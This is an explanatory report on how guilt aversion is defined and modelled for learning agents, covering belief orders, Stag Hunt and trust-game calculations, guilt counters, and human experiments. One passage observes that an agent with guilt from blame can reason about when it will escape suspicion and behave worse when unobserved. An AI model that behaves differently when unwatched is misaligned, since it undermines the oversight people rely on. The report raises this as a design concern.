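# Guilt in artificial agents: the beliefs about others it requires and how they are modelled

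## Guilt, expectations and how orders of belief are counted

Guilt aversion is a preference for not letting other people down. Someone who has it will give up money or convenience to avoid disappointing a person who was counting on them. Economists model it as a loss of utility, where utility is a number that ranks outcomes by how much a person wants them. In *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020) built the same loss into a program that learns by trial and error, hoping it would cooperate where selfish programs fail to.

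Disappointment depends on what the other person expected, and nobody can observe an expectation directly. An agent that wants to avoid disappointing its partner must therefore estimate what its partner expects. This takes what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, aims and intentions to others and use them to predict what they will do.

*Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2020) gives the example of a traveller who takes a taxi from the airport in a foreign country. She won't deal with the driver again, so a small tip would have no later consequences for her. She still tips exactly what she thinks he expects, because she would feel guilty giving less. If her belief about his expectation changed, her best tip would change too, even if her money and character stayed the same. Traditional game theory can't represent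 this because it makes utility depend only on outcomes. In what economists call a psychological game, a player's utility depends on beliefs as well as outcomes.

Dhami, Wei and al-Nowaihi (2016), in *Public goods games and psychological utility*, tell nearly the same story with two cities in it. Their traveller, John, tips every time in the city where tipping is the custom and never in the city where a tip is an insult, and he feels no remorse in either. His conscience is the same in both places, while his belief about the driver's belief differs. (The insult muddies the comparison a little, since the second driver may not want the money at all.)

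### In what sense a program "feels" guilt

The traveller who tips in full to avoid guilt has nothing to feel guilty about. Battigalli and Dufwenberg point out that an emotion can therefore determine who gets what without ever occurring, which seems obvious to economists but is less natural for psychologists, who mostly study guilt in people who feel it. *Guilt in Games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2007) had already gone further, arguing that guilt-adjusted utility can't be something a player experiences, because the player doesn't know what the other player believed and may not even see how the game ended. The player only tries to maximise its expected value.

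Nihonsugi, Numano and Haruno (2021) fit such a model to people in *Functional Connectivity Basis and Underlying Cognitive Mechanisms for Gender Differences*. They estimate how strongly each volunteer avoids disappointing a partner, and they also note that the estimate does not directly measure an experience of guilt. Because the volunteers were people, the researchers could compare the estimate with their answers to a questionnaire, including one about whether they had felt guilty. The estimate rose with these answers, though some of the correlations were only marginal.

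Nguyen and colleagues' agent, ToMAGA (Theory of Mind Agent with Guilt Aversion), represents guilt as a negative number that it adds to its own reward when its partner ends up with less than it estimates the partner expected. From here on, "guilt" in an artificial agent means only a penalty that depends on the agent's beliefs and affects its choices.

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, may contain something richer. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found internal representations of emotion concepts, including guilt, in the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and showed that such representations causally influence its behaviour. They use the term "functional emotions" and stress that these do not imply any subjective experience. If that caution is right for representations that formed during training on human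 writing, it applies even more strongly to a subtraction that a designer wrote into an agent's code.

### The claim, and guilt that gets by without it

Nguyen and colleagues write that to be guilt averse, an agent must be able to estimate what others will do and what others believe the agent itself will do. They contrast guilt with inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal payoffs, which requires no theory of mind because the agent only has to compare two payoffs.

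Whether the claim is true depends on the definition of guilt. In *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023) simulate populations whose members carry guilt as a counter. The counter goes up by one after each action the agent regards as wrong, and once it reaches a threshold, the agent may give up some of its payoff to lower it. Non-social guilt requires only that the agent be aware of its own state. Social guilt takes more from the agent's payoff, and the agent feels it only if its partner also feels guilty after doing wrong. The agent therefore has to observe its partner's guilt, but the partner's expectations play no part.

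Mehta and Shah's *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026) is closer to the economists' idea but still leaves out the belief. They train pairs of agents that take turns choosing, for both of them, between a safe payoff and a lottery. If the decider picks the lottery and the partner receives less than the lottery's average payout, the decider loses reward in proportion to the shortfall. The model uses the average payout in place of the partner's expectation, so the penalty is the same whether the partner expected the safe option or the lottery.

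The claim is not true of everything that researchers have called guilt. For the taxi passenger's kind of guilt, at least the part about the other's beliefs is close to true by definition, because an agent with no estimate of what its partner expected has nothing to compare the partner's payoff with. The definition can't settle whether human guilt follows perceived expectations in this way, or whether the estimate is useful in a learning program.

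### Three ways of counting

Researchers largely agree on what the two estimates are but disagree on what to call them. *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) uses the example of rock-paper-scissors. One player remembers that his opponent has mostly played paper, expects her to do so again, and plays scissors. He has a belief about her behaviour but not about what she thinks. Another player remembers that he has mostly played paper. He puts himself in his opponent's place, sees that she will expect paper and answer it with scissors, and therefore plays rock.

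De Weerd and colleagues call a player's belief about his opponent's behaviour zero-order and his belief about what she expects from him first-order. A player limited to zero-order beliefs cannot represent that his opponent has goals different from his own, so "zero-order theory of mind" means having no theory of mind. ToMAGA adopts both this numbering and their belief model.

Economists count orders of belief from one. For Battigalli and Dufwenberg, a first-order belief is about what the other players (and chance) will do, and a second-order belief is about the others' first-order beliefs. Dhami and colleagues label the taxi story the same way, so the driver's expectation of a tip is his first-order belief, and John's belief about that expectation is a second-order belief.

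A third system counts steps of reasoning. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) build agents out of language models and give each one an order. The order-0 agent treats its partner as part of the surroundings and makes no separate prediction about it. The order-1 agent assumes its partner is order-0 and predicts the partner's next action. This prediction is the "first-order belief". Confusingly, the order-2 agent's "second-order belief" is also a predicted action of the partner, reached through more steps of reasoning, so the order doesn't indicate what the belief is about. The belief that guilt needs occurs as an intermediate step, when the order-2 agent works out what its partner predicts the agent will do.

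| What the agent estimates | Battigalli and Dufwenberg | De Weerd and colleagues; Nguyen and colleagues | Mu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the partner will do | first-order belief | zero-order belief | first-order belief (of an order-1 agent) |
| What the partner believes the agent will do | second-order belief | first-order belief | the partner's first-order belief, as an order-2 agent reconstructs it |

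The term "higher-order" is also used inconsistently. De Weerd and colleagues reserve it for the second order and above, as in "Alice doesn't know that Bob knows that she is throwing him a surprise party". Mu and colleagues use it similarly, for reasoning about a partner who has a theory of mind of their own. Nguyen and colleagues, however, apply it to the zero-order and first-order pair, and write that guilt aversion needs "higher-order" theory of mind. Readers used to de Weerd's definition will take this to mean that a guilty agent must consider what its partner thinks the agent expects of the partner. ToMAGA has only one layer of belief about belief, so the claim is weaker than those readers would assume.

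The rest of this report uses de Weerd's numbering. A zero-order belief is an agent's estimate of what the other will do, and a first-order belief is its estimate of what the other believes the agent itself will do. Economists writing about guilt call the latter a second-order belief.

### The Stag Hunt

The taxi driver only sits and waits, so the passenger has no need to predict his behaviour. Zero-order beliefs start to matter once both parties act, as they do in the game on which Nguyen and colleagues test their agent. In the Stag Hunt two hunters choose at the same moment between a stag, which they can catch only together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. Hunting the stag counts as cooperating and hunting the hare as defecting. The main version has these payoffs:

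| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts stag** | 40 each | agent 0, partner 30 |
| **Agent hunts hare** | agent 30, partner 0 | 20 each |

A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by switching alone. Two stag hunters are in equilibrium because one who switches to hare gets 30 instead of 40. Two hare hunters are also in equilibrium because one who switches to stag gets 0 instead of 20. The hare hunters would each get twice as much from hunting stag, but only if they both switched.

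A selfish hunter's best choice therefore depends on the zero-order belief. If the partner hunts stag with probability *p*, hunting stag yields 40*p* on average and hunting hare yields 30*p* + 20(1 − *p*). The two are equal at *p* = 2/3, so stag is the better choice only for a hunter who thinks the partner is more than two-thirds likely to hunt stag. (There is also an equilibrium in which each hunter chooses stag with probability 2/3.) A hunter who puts the chance at one half expects 25 from hare and 20 from stag. Hunting hare also never yields less than 20. Nguyen and colleagues point to this worst case when they call mutual hare hunting the risk-dominant equilibrium, the one that cautious players favour. When programs begin by acting more or less at random, each faces a partner about as likely to hunt stag as hare, which is probably part of the reason selfish learners settle for hares.

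The payoffs vary between experiments. In the version where the hunters move around a small grid, Nguyen and colleagues divide all the payoffs by ten, which doesn't change the incentives. For a tournament among larger groups, they use 5, 4, 2 and 1 instead of 40, 30, 20 and 0. This lowers the break-even probability to one half, so the incentive to hunt hare is much weaker and cooperation should be easier to achieve.

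To see why guilt needs both beliefs, suppose the agent hunts the hare, and its partner had thought there was a 50% chance that the agent would join the stag hunt.

- If the partner went for the stag, the partner expected 20 on average and gets 0, a let-down of 20.
- If the partner also went for a hare, the partner expected 25 and gets 20, a let-down of 5.

The agent's first-order belief is the same in both cases, but the guilt differs fourfold because of what the partner did. If the partner instead hunted stag and was certain of the agent's help, they expected 40 and get 0. The let-down doubles from 20 to 40, this time because of the first-order belief. An agent that gets either estimate wrong will feel too guilty or not guilty enough.

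### The trust game

Experiments on guilt in people often use a trust game. Player A can stay out and take a safe payment, or go in and let player B decide the outcome. B can then cooperate, which pays A well, or defect, which pays B more at A's expense. In the version that Nihonsugi and colleagues use, A also states how likely they think B is to cooperate, and B sees this figure before choosing.

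In the worked example, the figure is 80%. If A goes in and B cooperates, A receives 780 yen and B receives 650. If B defects, A receives 220 and B receives 910. A purely selfish B defects to get the extra 260 yen. A foresees this and stays out, because staying out always pays A more than going in when B defects. This is the equilibrium for selfish players, although both would receive more if A went in and B cooperated.

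A guilt-averse B also considers how far A's payment falls short of what A expected. With a belief of 80%, A expects 668 yen on average, so defection leaves A 448 yen short. B will cooperate if each yen of shortfall lowers B's utility by more than about 0.58 yen. Had A stated 60%, the shortfall would be 336 yen and the threshold about 0.77 yen. Inequity aversion also gives B a reason to cooperate, since the gap between the two payments is 130 yen after cooperation and 690 after defection, but the strength of that reason does not depend on A's belief. An experimenter can therefore tell the two motives apart by varying the stated belief separately from the payments.

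*Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) uses an earlier version of the game that adds luck. If A stays out, both players get $5. If A goes in, B can either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that pays A $12 with probability 5/6 and nothing otherwise. An A who goes in and gets nothing can't tell from the payoff alone whether B took the $14 or the roll failed.

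### Learning from a reward

When economists like Battigalli and Dufwenberg solve these games for guilt-averse players, they require that in equilibrium no player wants to switch strategies and that the players' beliefs about each other's beliefs are correct. A learning program, however, has to estimate those beliefs from what it observes, and its estimates may be poor.

ToMAGA does so during reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a score. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Its policy is its current rule for choosing actions, which gives either the action to take in each situation or the probability of taking each action. Many such programs also keep a value function, which estimates the total reward to come.

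Reward shaping means adding a term to the reward from which an agent learns. Designers often do this to speed up learning, and they may want the best policy to stay the same. Mehta and Shah mention potential-based shaping, which keeps it the same under stated conditions. Nguyen and colleagues instead want the added term to change the game. They prove that if the agents are sensitive enough to guilt, and each thinks the other expects more than the 20 that each gets when both hunt hares, then hunting hares together is no longer an equilibrium, while hunting the stag together still is.

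## Choosing the kind of guilt and the depth of belief it needs

A designer who wants to subtract guilt from a reward needs a numerical definition of it. The usual source is Battigalli and Dufwenberg, who defined two kinds of guilt in 2007. A player with simple guilt is bothered by how much they let someone down, while a player with guilt from blame is bothered by how much the other person believes they intended to. Both definitions allow any number of players and chance moves, but an agent and one partner are enough to show how they work.

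### Simple guilt, step by step

The calculation starts from *E*, the payoff that the partner expects before play begins. The partner has a plan for their own moves and assigns a probability to each thing the agent (or chance) might do. *E* is the sum of the partner's payoffs in each case, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose the game then ends in outcome *z*, which pays the partner *m*(*z*). The let-down is the shortfall:

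*D*(*z*) = max{0, *E* − *m*(*z*)}

A partner who gets more than they expected has no let-down, and the agent earns no credit for the surplus.

The agent may not be responsible for the whole shortfall. Battigalli and Dufwenberg therefore hold everyone else's moves fixed, work out the let-down under each strategy the agent could have used, and subtract the smallest:

*G*(*z*) = *D*(*z*) − (smallest let-down available to the agent)

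If the partner expected 10 and got 2, but could have got 7 had the agent acted differently, the let-down is 8 and the agent's share of it is 5. The agent's utility is then

*U*(*z*) = agent's own payoff − θ*G*(*z*)

where θ, the guilt sensitivity, sets how much utility the agent loses per unit of let-down. With several partners, each has their own θ and *G*, so an agent can mind disappointing one more than another.

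Subtracting the unavoidable part doesn't change what the agent does, because that part is the same whichever strategy the agent picks. Battigalli and Dufwenberg subtracted that part in 2007 because a player can't be guilty of what others did. Their later survey omits the subtraction for simplicity, and a designer can do the same.

*E* depends on the partner's first-order belief, which is what the partner thought the agent would do. The only way to avoid estimating this belief is to replace *E* with a fixed number, as Mehta and Shah do, which makes the agent's preferences depend only on payoffs.

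In an example that Battigalli and Dufwenberg take from Nielsen and Sebald, a student's guilt depends on what she thinks her friend expects. Her exam is on the morning after his birthday party. She could take it two weeks later, but would rather get it over with. If he knows about the later date, he expects her to come, and she would feel guilty for staying away. If he doesn't know, he thinks the exam is a good excuse and doesn't expect her, so she can stay away without guilt. She therefore has a reason not to tell him about the later date. An agent with simple guilt has the same incentive to keep its partner's expectations low.

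### When the agent must also predict the partner

The let-down also depends on the partner's move, so the agent needs a zero-order belief, a prediction of that move, whenever the move is still unknown. B doesn't need one in the trust game because B chooses after seeing A go in. In the Stag Hunt, both players choose at once, so each needs one.

Let *p* be the probability, in the agent's estimate, that the partner hunts stag, and let *q* be the probability that the agent thinks the partner assigns to the agent hunting stag. With the payoffs given earlier, an agent that hunts hare lets a stag-hunting partner down by 40*q* and a hare-hunting partner by 10*q*. The average let-down is *q*(10 + 30*p*). An agent that hunts stag never lets the partner down. Stag is therefore the better choice if

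θ > (20 − 30*p*) / (*q*(10 + 30*p*))

If both probabilities are one half, a sensitivity above 0.4 is enough. If *p* falls to one quarter and *q* stays the same, the threshold rises to about 1.43. An agent that had already watched its partner set off after a hare would know that *p* was 0, so it would need a sensitivity above 4 and would only have to estimate *q*.

Even then, the partner's move can be evidence about *q*. In a simple trust game in the survey, A can keep $5 by staying out. If A goes in, B can share, which leaves each with $10, or grab $14 and leave A with nothing. B can infer from A going in that A expected at least $5, since going in would otherwise have been irrational. Grabbing then lets A down by at least $5, so any B with a sensitivity above 0.8 will share without knowing exactly what A expected.

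### The trust game and inequity aversion

The earlier calculation for the trust game of Nihonsugi and colleagues works for any belief A holds about whether B will cooperate. If B defects, B gets 910 yen and A gets 220. If B cooperates, B gets 650 and A gets 780. If A puts the chance of cooperation at τ, A expects 780τ + 220(1 − τ). Defection leaves A with 220, so the let-down is 560τ. B cooperates if 910 − 560τθ is less than 650, so θ must exceed 260/(560τ), or about 0.46/τ.

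If B is inequity-averse, with sensitivity α to the gap between the two payments, cooperating is worth 650 − 130α to B and defecting is worth 910 − 690α. B therefore cooperates if α exceeds 260/560, again about 0.46, regardless of τ.

| A's belief that B will cooperate | Payment A expects | Let-down if B defects | Guilt sensitivity B needs to cooperate | Inequity sensitivity B needs to cooperate |
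|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 668 | 448 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| 0.2 | 332 | 112 | 2.32 | 0.46 |

A guilt-averse B with a sensitivity of 1 cooperates with the hopeful A and defects against the doubtful one. An inequity-averse B treats both the same. The 0.2 case only illustrates the formula, because Nihonsugi and colleagues never showed their volunteers a belief below 60%, reasoning that an A that doubtful would be expected to stay out.

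A person can have both motives, and Nihonsugi and colleagues put both penalties into one utility function. If B's two sensitivities are each 0.3, neither motive alone is enough to make B cooperate. When A's belief is 0.8, the penalties for defecting are about 134 for guilt and 168 for extra inequity, which together exceed the 260 yen gain, so B cooperates. When A's belief is 0.2, the guilt penalty falls to about 34 and B defects.

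Some of the literature on inequity uses "guilt" to mean the dislike of getting more than the other person. Nihonsugi and colleagues warn that this is completely different from the guilt in their model. An agent with this dislike may still need a zero-order belief to predict how large the gap will be if it has to choose before it knows the partner's move.

Reciprocity, the wish to repay kindness with kindness, also depends on beliefs about beliefs, but it has the opposite effect to guilt. Battigalli and Dufwenberg point out that if A is confident that B will share, A expects to do well by going in and expects B to gain less from it, so going in is less kind. If B believes A is confident, reciprocity therefore gives B less reason to share, while guilt aversion gives B more.

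### Two oddities of simple guilt

The formula counts shortfalls but ignores surpluses, so it can make an agent too cautious for its partner's good. In one of the 2007 examples, Ann chooses between a safe $5 for Bob and a gamble that pays him $12 or nothing with equal odds. Her own payoff is the same either way. Suppose Bob expects her to gamble, and so expects $6 on average. The gamble leaves him $6 short half the time, an average shortfall of $3, whereas the safe payment always leaves him $1 short. If Ann is at all guilt averse, she chooses the safe payment, although it pays Bob less on average.

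The formula also treats every expectation as legitimate. If the taxi driver expects the passenger to hand over everything in her wallet, keeping any of it counts as letting him down. Battigalli and Dufwenberg acknowledge that a real passenger might find such a driver obnoxious and enjoy giving him nothing. They left out the distinction between legitimate and illegitimate expectations to keep the model simple, but the example suggests that people consider what they owe as well as what the other person expects.

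### Guilt from blame

Guilt from blame depends on what the partner concludes about the agent's intentions. Battigalli and Dufwenberg build it on top of simple guilt:

1. Before play, the agent has a plan, a belief about how the others will move, and a belief about what the partner expects. The average of *G* under this plan and these beliefs is the let-down that the agent expects to cause.
2. When the game ends, the partner estimates that quantity from whatever they can observe. This estimate is the blame.
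3. The agent's utility is its own payoff minus θ times the blame.

Blame adds further levels of belief. In the economists' numbering, the agent's belief about what the partner expected is second-order, and the partner's belief about that belief is third-order. The partner's blame depends on this third-order belief. The agent can't observe the blame either, so to choose an action it needs a fourth-order belief about what the partner will think the agent thought the partner expected. In de Weerd's numbering, this belief is third-order.

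Battigalli and Dufwenberg use an example of theft to show how the two kinds of guilt differ. Cleo has $2 and makes no decisions. Ann and Bob decide simultaneously whether to steal from her. A lone thief gets the $2, and two thieves get $1 each. Either way, Cleo ends up with nothing and sees only that her money is gone.

Suppose that Ann and Bob each have a guilt sensitivity of 1.5 and that everyone expects both to be honest. Under simple guilt, a lone thief gains 2 and loses 1.5 × 2 = 3, so neither steals. Under guilt from blame, the loss depends on whom Cleo suspects. She considers two thieves far less likely than one, so her probabilities that Ann stole and that Bob stole add up to 1, and at least one of them is no more than half. If she suspects them equally, a thief expects a penalty of 1.5 × 2 × ½ = 1.5 against a gain of 2, and steals. Under guilt from blame, both can stay honest only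 if the sensitivity is at least 2.

Chance can hide B's responsibility in the same way, as in the version of the trust game with the die. Battigalli and Dufwenberg consider a B who is sure that A was certain of B's cooperation. This B expects A to attribute the loss to the die, so under guilt from blame B can take the $14 however sensitive B is to guilt. B would still feel simple guilt, because A gets less than expected whether or not A knows why. If A gets nothing and the experimenter tells A what B chose, the two kinds of guilt again have similar effects.

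Guilt from blame is therefore a risky choice for anyone who wants an agent to behave well when nobody is watching. It requires deeper beliefs than simple guilt does, and the agent can use those beliefs to work out when it will escape suspicion.

### Guilt as a counter

Cimpeanu and colleagues use a guilt counter that needs no estimate of anyone's expectations. It comes from *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2017), which took the basic idea from a model of battlefield robots. In that model, a robot's guilt value rises after each wrongful lethal action, and at a set threshold the robot can no longer take lethal action. The 2017 paper replaced this restriction with self-punishment, in which the agent gives up some payoff to lower its counter.

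The agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Higher-earning strategies spread through the population. Some agents never feel guilt. Others feel it at the first defection, after which some keep defecting and others switch to cooperating.

In one version, guilt follows every defection, whatever the partner did. Defectors who never feel guilt took over the population at every guilt penalty the researchers tried. In the other version, an agent feels guilty only if its partner cooperated, or defected and then visibly made amends. Agents that defected once, punished themselves and then cooperated could spread in this version, provided the punishment was moderate. If it was too light, agents that punished themselves but kept defecting did better,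 and if it was too severe, agents without guilt did better.

Pereira and colleagues criticise an earlier model, which added a guilt term to an agent's utility, for ignoring the social role of guilt. The criticism doesn't fit simple guilt very well, because simple guilt depends on another person's expectations. But simple guilt does ignore whether the partner deserves consideration. A partner who plans to defect but expects the agent to cooperate will be disappointed if the agent also defects, and the formula penalises the agent for that disappointment. The simulations suggest that an agent with simple guilt would be easy to exploit.

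Observing a partner's guilt takes effort, and Cimpeanu and colleagues asked whether the effort pays. They put social and non-social guilt into the same population and charged social agents an extra cost. Six strategies competed: unconditional cooperators, defectors without guilt, and four kinds of guilty agent, which were social or non-social and either switched to cooperation after their first defection or did not. The researchers ran the competition in three settings:

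- a population of 100 in which everyone met everyone
- a square grid of 900 in which each agent met four neighbours
- networks of 1,000 in which a few agents had very many links and most had few

When every agent could interact with every other, only social guilt evolved, and only when the extra cost of observing partners (the social cost) was small. It did best when the cost of guilt roughly equalled the cost of cooperating. Non-social agents displaced social ones because they avoided the social cost, but defectors without guilt then exploited them. Social agents could then displace those defectors, and the cycle began again. In games of ten rounds, with a benefit from cooperation of 2 and a cost of 1, social guilt has an advantage over these defectors only if the guilt cost plus eleven times the social cost is below 9.

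On the grid, guilty strategies survived over a much wider range of costs. When the benefit was 2 and there was little or no social cost, social guilt dominated for guilt costs between about 1 and 8. Non-social guilt did best in the uneven networks. When the benefit was 4, it became common across the whole range of costs, because guilty agents formed clusters that protected them from defectors. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2025), the published version of the study, reports the same pattern.

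In these simulations, guilt can sustain cooperation without any beliefs about beliefs. The modellers could leave out expectations partly because they had already decided that defection is wrong. An agent with such a counter could not work out for itself that a tip is a duty in one city and an insult in another. Unlike simple guilt, the counter acts after the wrong and leads to a change of behaviour. Battigalli and Dufwenberg acknowledge that their formula for simple guilt represents only how unpleasant guilt is and omits the urge to repair the damage.

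### Whether breaking a rule is enough

People may also feel guilty for breaking a rule, regardless of what others expected of them. Emotion Researcher's *The Evolutionary Puzzle of Guilt* notes that people in clinical and empirical studies often say they feel guilty about a past action that broke an accepted social or moral standard. If breaking a standard is enough for guilt, then guilt does not require a theory of mind.

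Mancini and Gangemi (2021), in *Deontological and Altruistic Guilt Feelings*, argue that there are two separate feelings of guilt. Altruistic guilt comes from having harmed or failed someone, and deontological guilt from having broken a moral rule one has adopted. Someone who keeps a wallet found in the street may think of the owner's distress, the commandment against stealing, or both. One of their examples of breaking a rule without a victim is a well-known story about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret and with contraception, and are happy about it afterwards. Most people who hear the story judge the act wrong. Mancini and Gangemi infer that most would feel guilty in the siblings' place, but this is a supposition, because condemning a stranger is different from feeling guilty oneself.

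Their experimental evidence is more direct. In the trolley dilemma, a person can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Volunteers induced to feel deontological guilt tended to leave the lever alone, while those induced to feel altruistic guilt tended to pull it. In a brain-imaging study, altruistic guilt activated medial prefrontal areas, which other studies link with inferring other people's mental states, whereas deontological guilt activated the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex. Mancini and Gangemi advise caution here, because the medial prefrontal cortex takes part in many other processes. Clinical researchers still use the distinction. According to *Deontological guilt differentially affects moral behaviour* (2026), people with obsessive-compulsive disorder appear particularly sensitive to deontological guilt.

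Altruistic guilt doesn't match the economists' definition either. In one of Mancini and Gangemi's cases, a doctor was called to her dying grandmother's bedside but went back to her ward to tell a patient that she couldn't see him that day. Her grandmother died while she was away, and days later the doctor still felt very guilty. But her grandmother had been in a coma and couldn't expect anything. The doctor cared about her grandmother's good, which is different from estimating what her grandmother thought she would do.

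The psychologists on the other side hold that guilt is about relationships. In *Guilt*, Baumeister, Stillwell and Heatherton (1994) reviewed several bodies of research to assess the view that guilt happens between people as much as inside them. Battigalli and Dufwenberg cite this paper in support of their model because it says people feel guilty for failing to live up to their partners' expectations. But it also gives harm, loss or distress to a relationship partner as the typical cause of guilt, and people can cause any of these without disappointing an expectation.

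Ent and Baumeister (2016) describe some of the evidence for this view in *The Functions of Guilt*. In one study, people wrote about a time when they had made someone feel guilty or someone had made them feel guilty. Of more than 100 accounts, 93% concerned a close relationship and only one described guilt towards a stranger. In another study, guilt-prone people were better at retelling a quarrel from the other person's side, which supports a link between guilt and theory of mind. In a third, participants were told to roll a die in private to decide whether someone else got a pleasant or a tedious task. Guilt-prone participants assigned the pleasant task more often than chance would predict, so some of them had probably lied to the experimenter to spare a stranger the tedious one.

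Ent and Baumeister concede that people also feel guilty about breaking a diet, surviving when others died, or keeping a job when colleagues lose theirs. They reply that dieters often want to look attractive to others, and that others may resent survivors and employees who keep their jobs. These replies make the theory hard to test, because almost any failing could affect some relationship. They also concern what guilt is for, which is a separate question from what a person must work out to feel it. Guilt might have evolved to protect relationships and still work through rules that people follow without thinking about anyone's expectations.

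One way to reconcile rules with expectations is to assume that people dislike departing from what others believe is right, as in a model by d'Adda and co-authors that Battigalli and Dufwenberg describe. Suppose a taxi driver has learned that foreigners never tip but still thinks they should. A foreign passenger with simple guilt can leave nothing, because the driver expected nothing, but one who cares about the driver's view of what is right will tip. She still needs a belief about the driver's belief, but his belief is about what she ought to do. A passenger who has adopted the rule as her own doesn't need a belief about his belief at all.

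### The beliefs each kind needs

Simple guilt needs both of the estimates that Nguyen and colleagues name, but only while the partner's move is unknown. The other kinds of guilt and related motives need different beliefs.

| Kind of guilt or related motive | What the penalty depends on | Prediction of the partner's move | Belief about the partner's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple guilt | the partner's shortfall against what they expected | only if the move is still unknown | first-order |
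| Guilt from blame | how far the partner thinks the agent meant to let them down | yes, as part of what the agent expected to cause | up to third-order (fourth in economists' numbering) |
| Dislike of violating others' standards | what others think the agent ought to do | only if the standard depends on it | yes, about what is right |
| Inequity aversion | the gap between payoffs | only if the move is still unknown | none |
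| Non-social guilt (counter) | the agent's own wrong acts | none | none |
| Social guilt (counter) | the agent's wrong acts and the partner's conduct and guilt | none, if the agent can observe them | none |
| Deontological guilt | a rule the agent has made its own | only if the rule depends on it | none |

For the Stag Hunt, a designer who wants guilt to respond to expectations has little reason to go beyond the first-order belief. Battigalli and Dufwenberg proved that in two-player games with simultaneous moves and no element of chance, simple guilt and guilt from blame lead to the same equilibria in which neither player randomises. The proof assumes that the players' beliefs are correct, which may not be true of a program that is still learning. The result also doesn't extend to games played in several steps, such as the Stag Hunt on a grid, where the choice between the two kinds of guilt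 could affect the agents' behaviour.

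## Checking whether human guilt follows perceived expectations

The formula for simple guilt predicts that people will give more when they think their partner expects more, even if the partner and the money at stake stay the same. A designer who plans to use the formula in an agent might want to know whether people behave this way.

The prediction is hard to test because experimenters can neither see a person's first-order belief nor set it directly. Some ask participants to report it. Others show participants what their partner expects, or separate a promise from the expectation it creates. Most use the trust game or the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the result. Attanasi, Rimbaud and Villeval (2023) report in *Guilt Aversion in (New) Games* that 77% of published experiments on guilt aversion that use psychological game theory focus on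 these two games.

### Asking people what others expect

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg had 230 pairs of participants in California play the trust game with the die, in which B gives up $4 by rolling for A's benefit. Every B chose whether to roll without knowing whether A had gone in. The experimenters first mentioned beliefs after these choices, when they asked each A to guess what share of the Bs had rolled, and each B to guess the average answer of the As who went in. A guess within five percentage points earned $5.

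Rolling gives A $10 on average, so if B thinks A puts the chance of a roll at τ, not rolling lets A down by $10τ. B then needs a guilt sensitivity of at least 0.4/τ to choose to roll, a threshold that falls as τ rises, as in the other trust game. If sensitivity varies from person to person but is unrelated to τ, Bs who report a higher τ should roll more often.

They did so in all five versions of the game, which differed in who could send a message beforehand and in what each player got if A stayed out.

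| Version | Pairs | Bs who rolled | Average guess of Bs who rolled | Average guess of Bs who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages, $5 each if A stays out | 45 | 44% | 54 | 40 |
| B can write to A, $5 | 42 | 67% | 73 | 45 |
| A can write to B, $5 | 46 | 39% | 70 | 50 |
| No messages, $7 | 48 | 25% | 69 | 42 |
| B can write to A, $7 | 49 | 49% | 67 | 37 |

### The projection objection

The false consensus effect, people's tendency to assume that others think as they do, could also explain these gaps. A B who rolls simply out of generosity may assume that most Bs roll and that the As know this, and so report a high guess. The choice, or the generosity behind it, would then explain the belief. The experiments in *Testing Guilt Aversion* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2007) started from this objection.

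Supposing that others share one's inclinations can be reasonable. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, points out that if people's inclinations really are alike, a person's own inclination is evidence about everyone else's. Paying participants for accurate guesses therefore doesn't remove the problem. Asking for their guesses after the choice prevents the question from influencing the choice, but it also lets them report a belief that suits what they have just done.

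Guilt aversion does predict the pattern in the table. In *Incomplete Information Models of Guilt Aversion in the Trust Game*, Attanasi, Battigalli and Manzoni (2014) modelled players who differ in guilt sensitivity and beliefs, and who don't know each other's. In their game, B shares if sensitivity multiplied by the first-order belief exceeds 1. Under mild assumptions, Bs who share will on average hold higher beliefs than those who don't. But generosity combined with projection predicts the same correlation, so the correlation can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

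### Showing people what their partner expects

Instead of relying on B's guess about what A expected, Ellingsen and colleagues asked A directly, paid for accuracy, and showed B the answer before B decided. A didn't know the answer would be passed on, so A had no reason to exaggerate it, and B knew that A hadn't known. Projection can't produce a correlation here, because the belief comes from A.

They ran three experiments with 455 students in Sweden and Norway. In the dictator game, students in Stockholm divided 120 kronor in private, so that even the experimenters couldn't tell who gave what. In a trust game in Bergen, A could send 50 kroner, which the experimenters multiplied by five, and B decided how much of the 250 to return. The last experiment, also in Bergen, repeated the game with the die.

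| Game | Pairs analysed | What receivers expected on average | What deciders did | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | 84 | 32% of the money | gave 24% | −0.075 |
| Trust game with returns | 88 | 41% of the money | returned 43% | 0.085 |
| Trust game with a die | 44 | 43% of Bs to roll | 61% rolled | −0.071 |

None of the correlations differs significantly from zero. In the game with the die, Bs who rolled had seen an average expectation of 41.6%, compared with 45.7% for those who didn't. When Charness and Dufwenberg asked Bs for their beliefs in the same game, the average was about 15 points higher among those who rolled. Ellingsen and colleagues conclude that projection may well have produced the earlier result.

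This is strong evidence against a large effect, but a modest one is still possible. By a standard calculation, the data from the trust game with returns are compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.13 and 0.29. Each decider also saw only one expectation, so if a few people care a lot about expectations and most don't care at all, differences in generosity between deciders could easily hide the effect.

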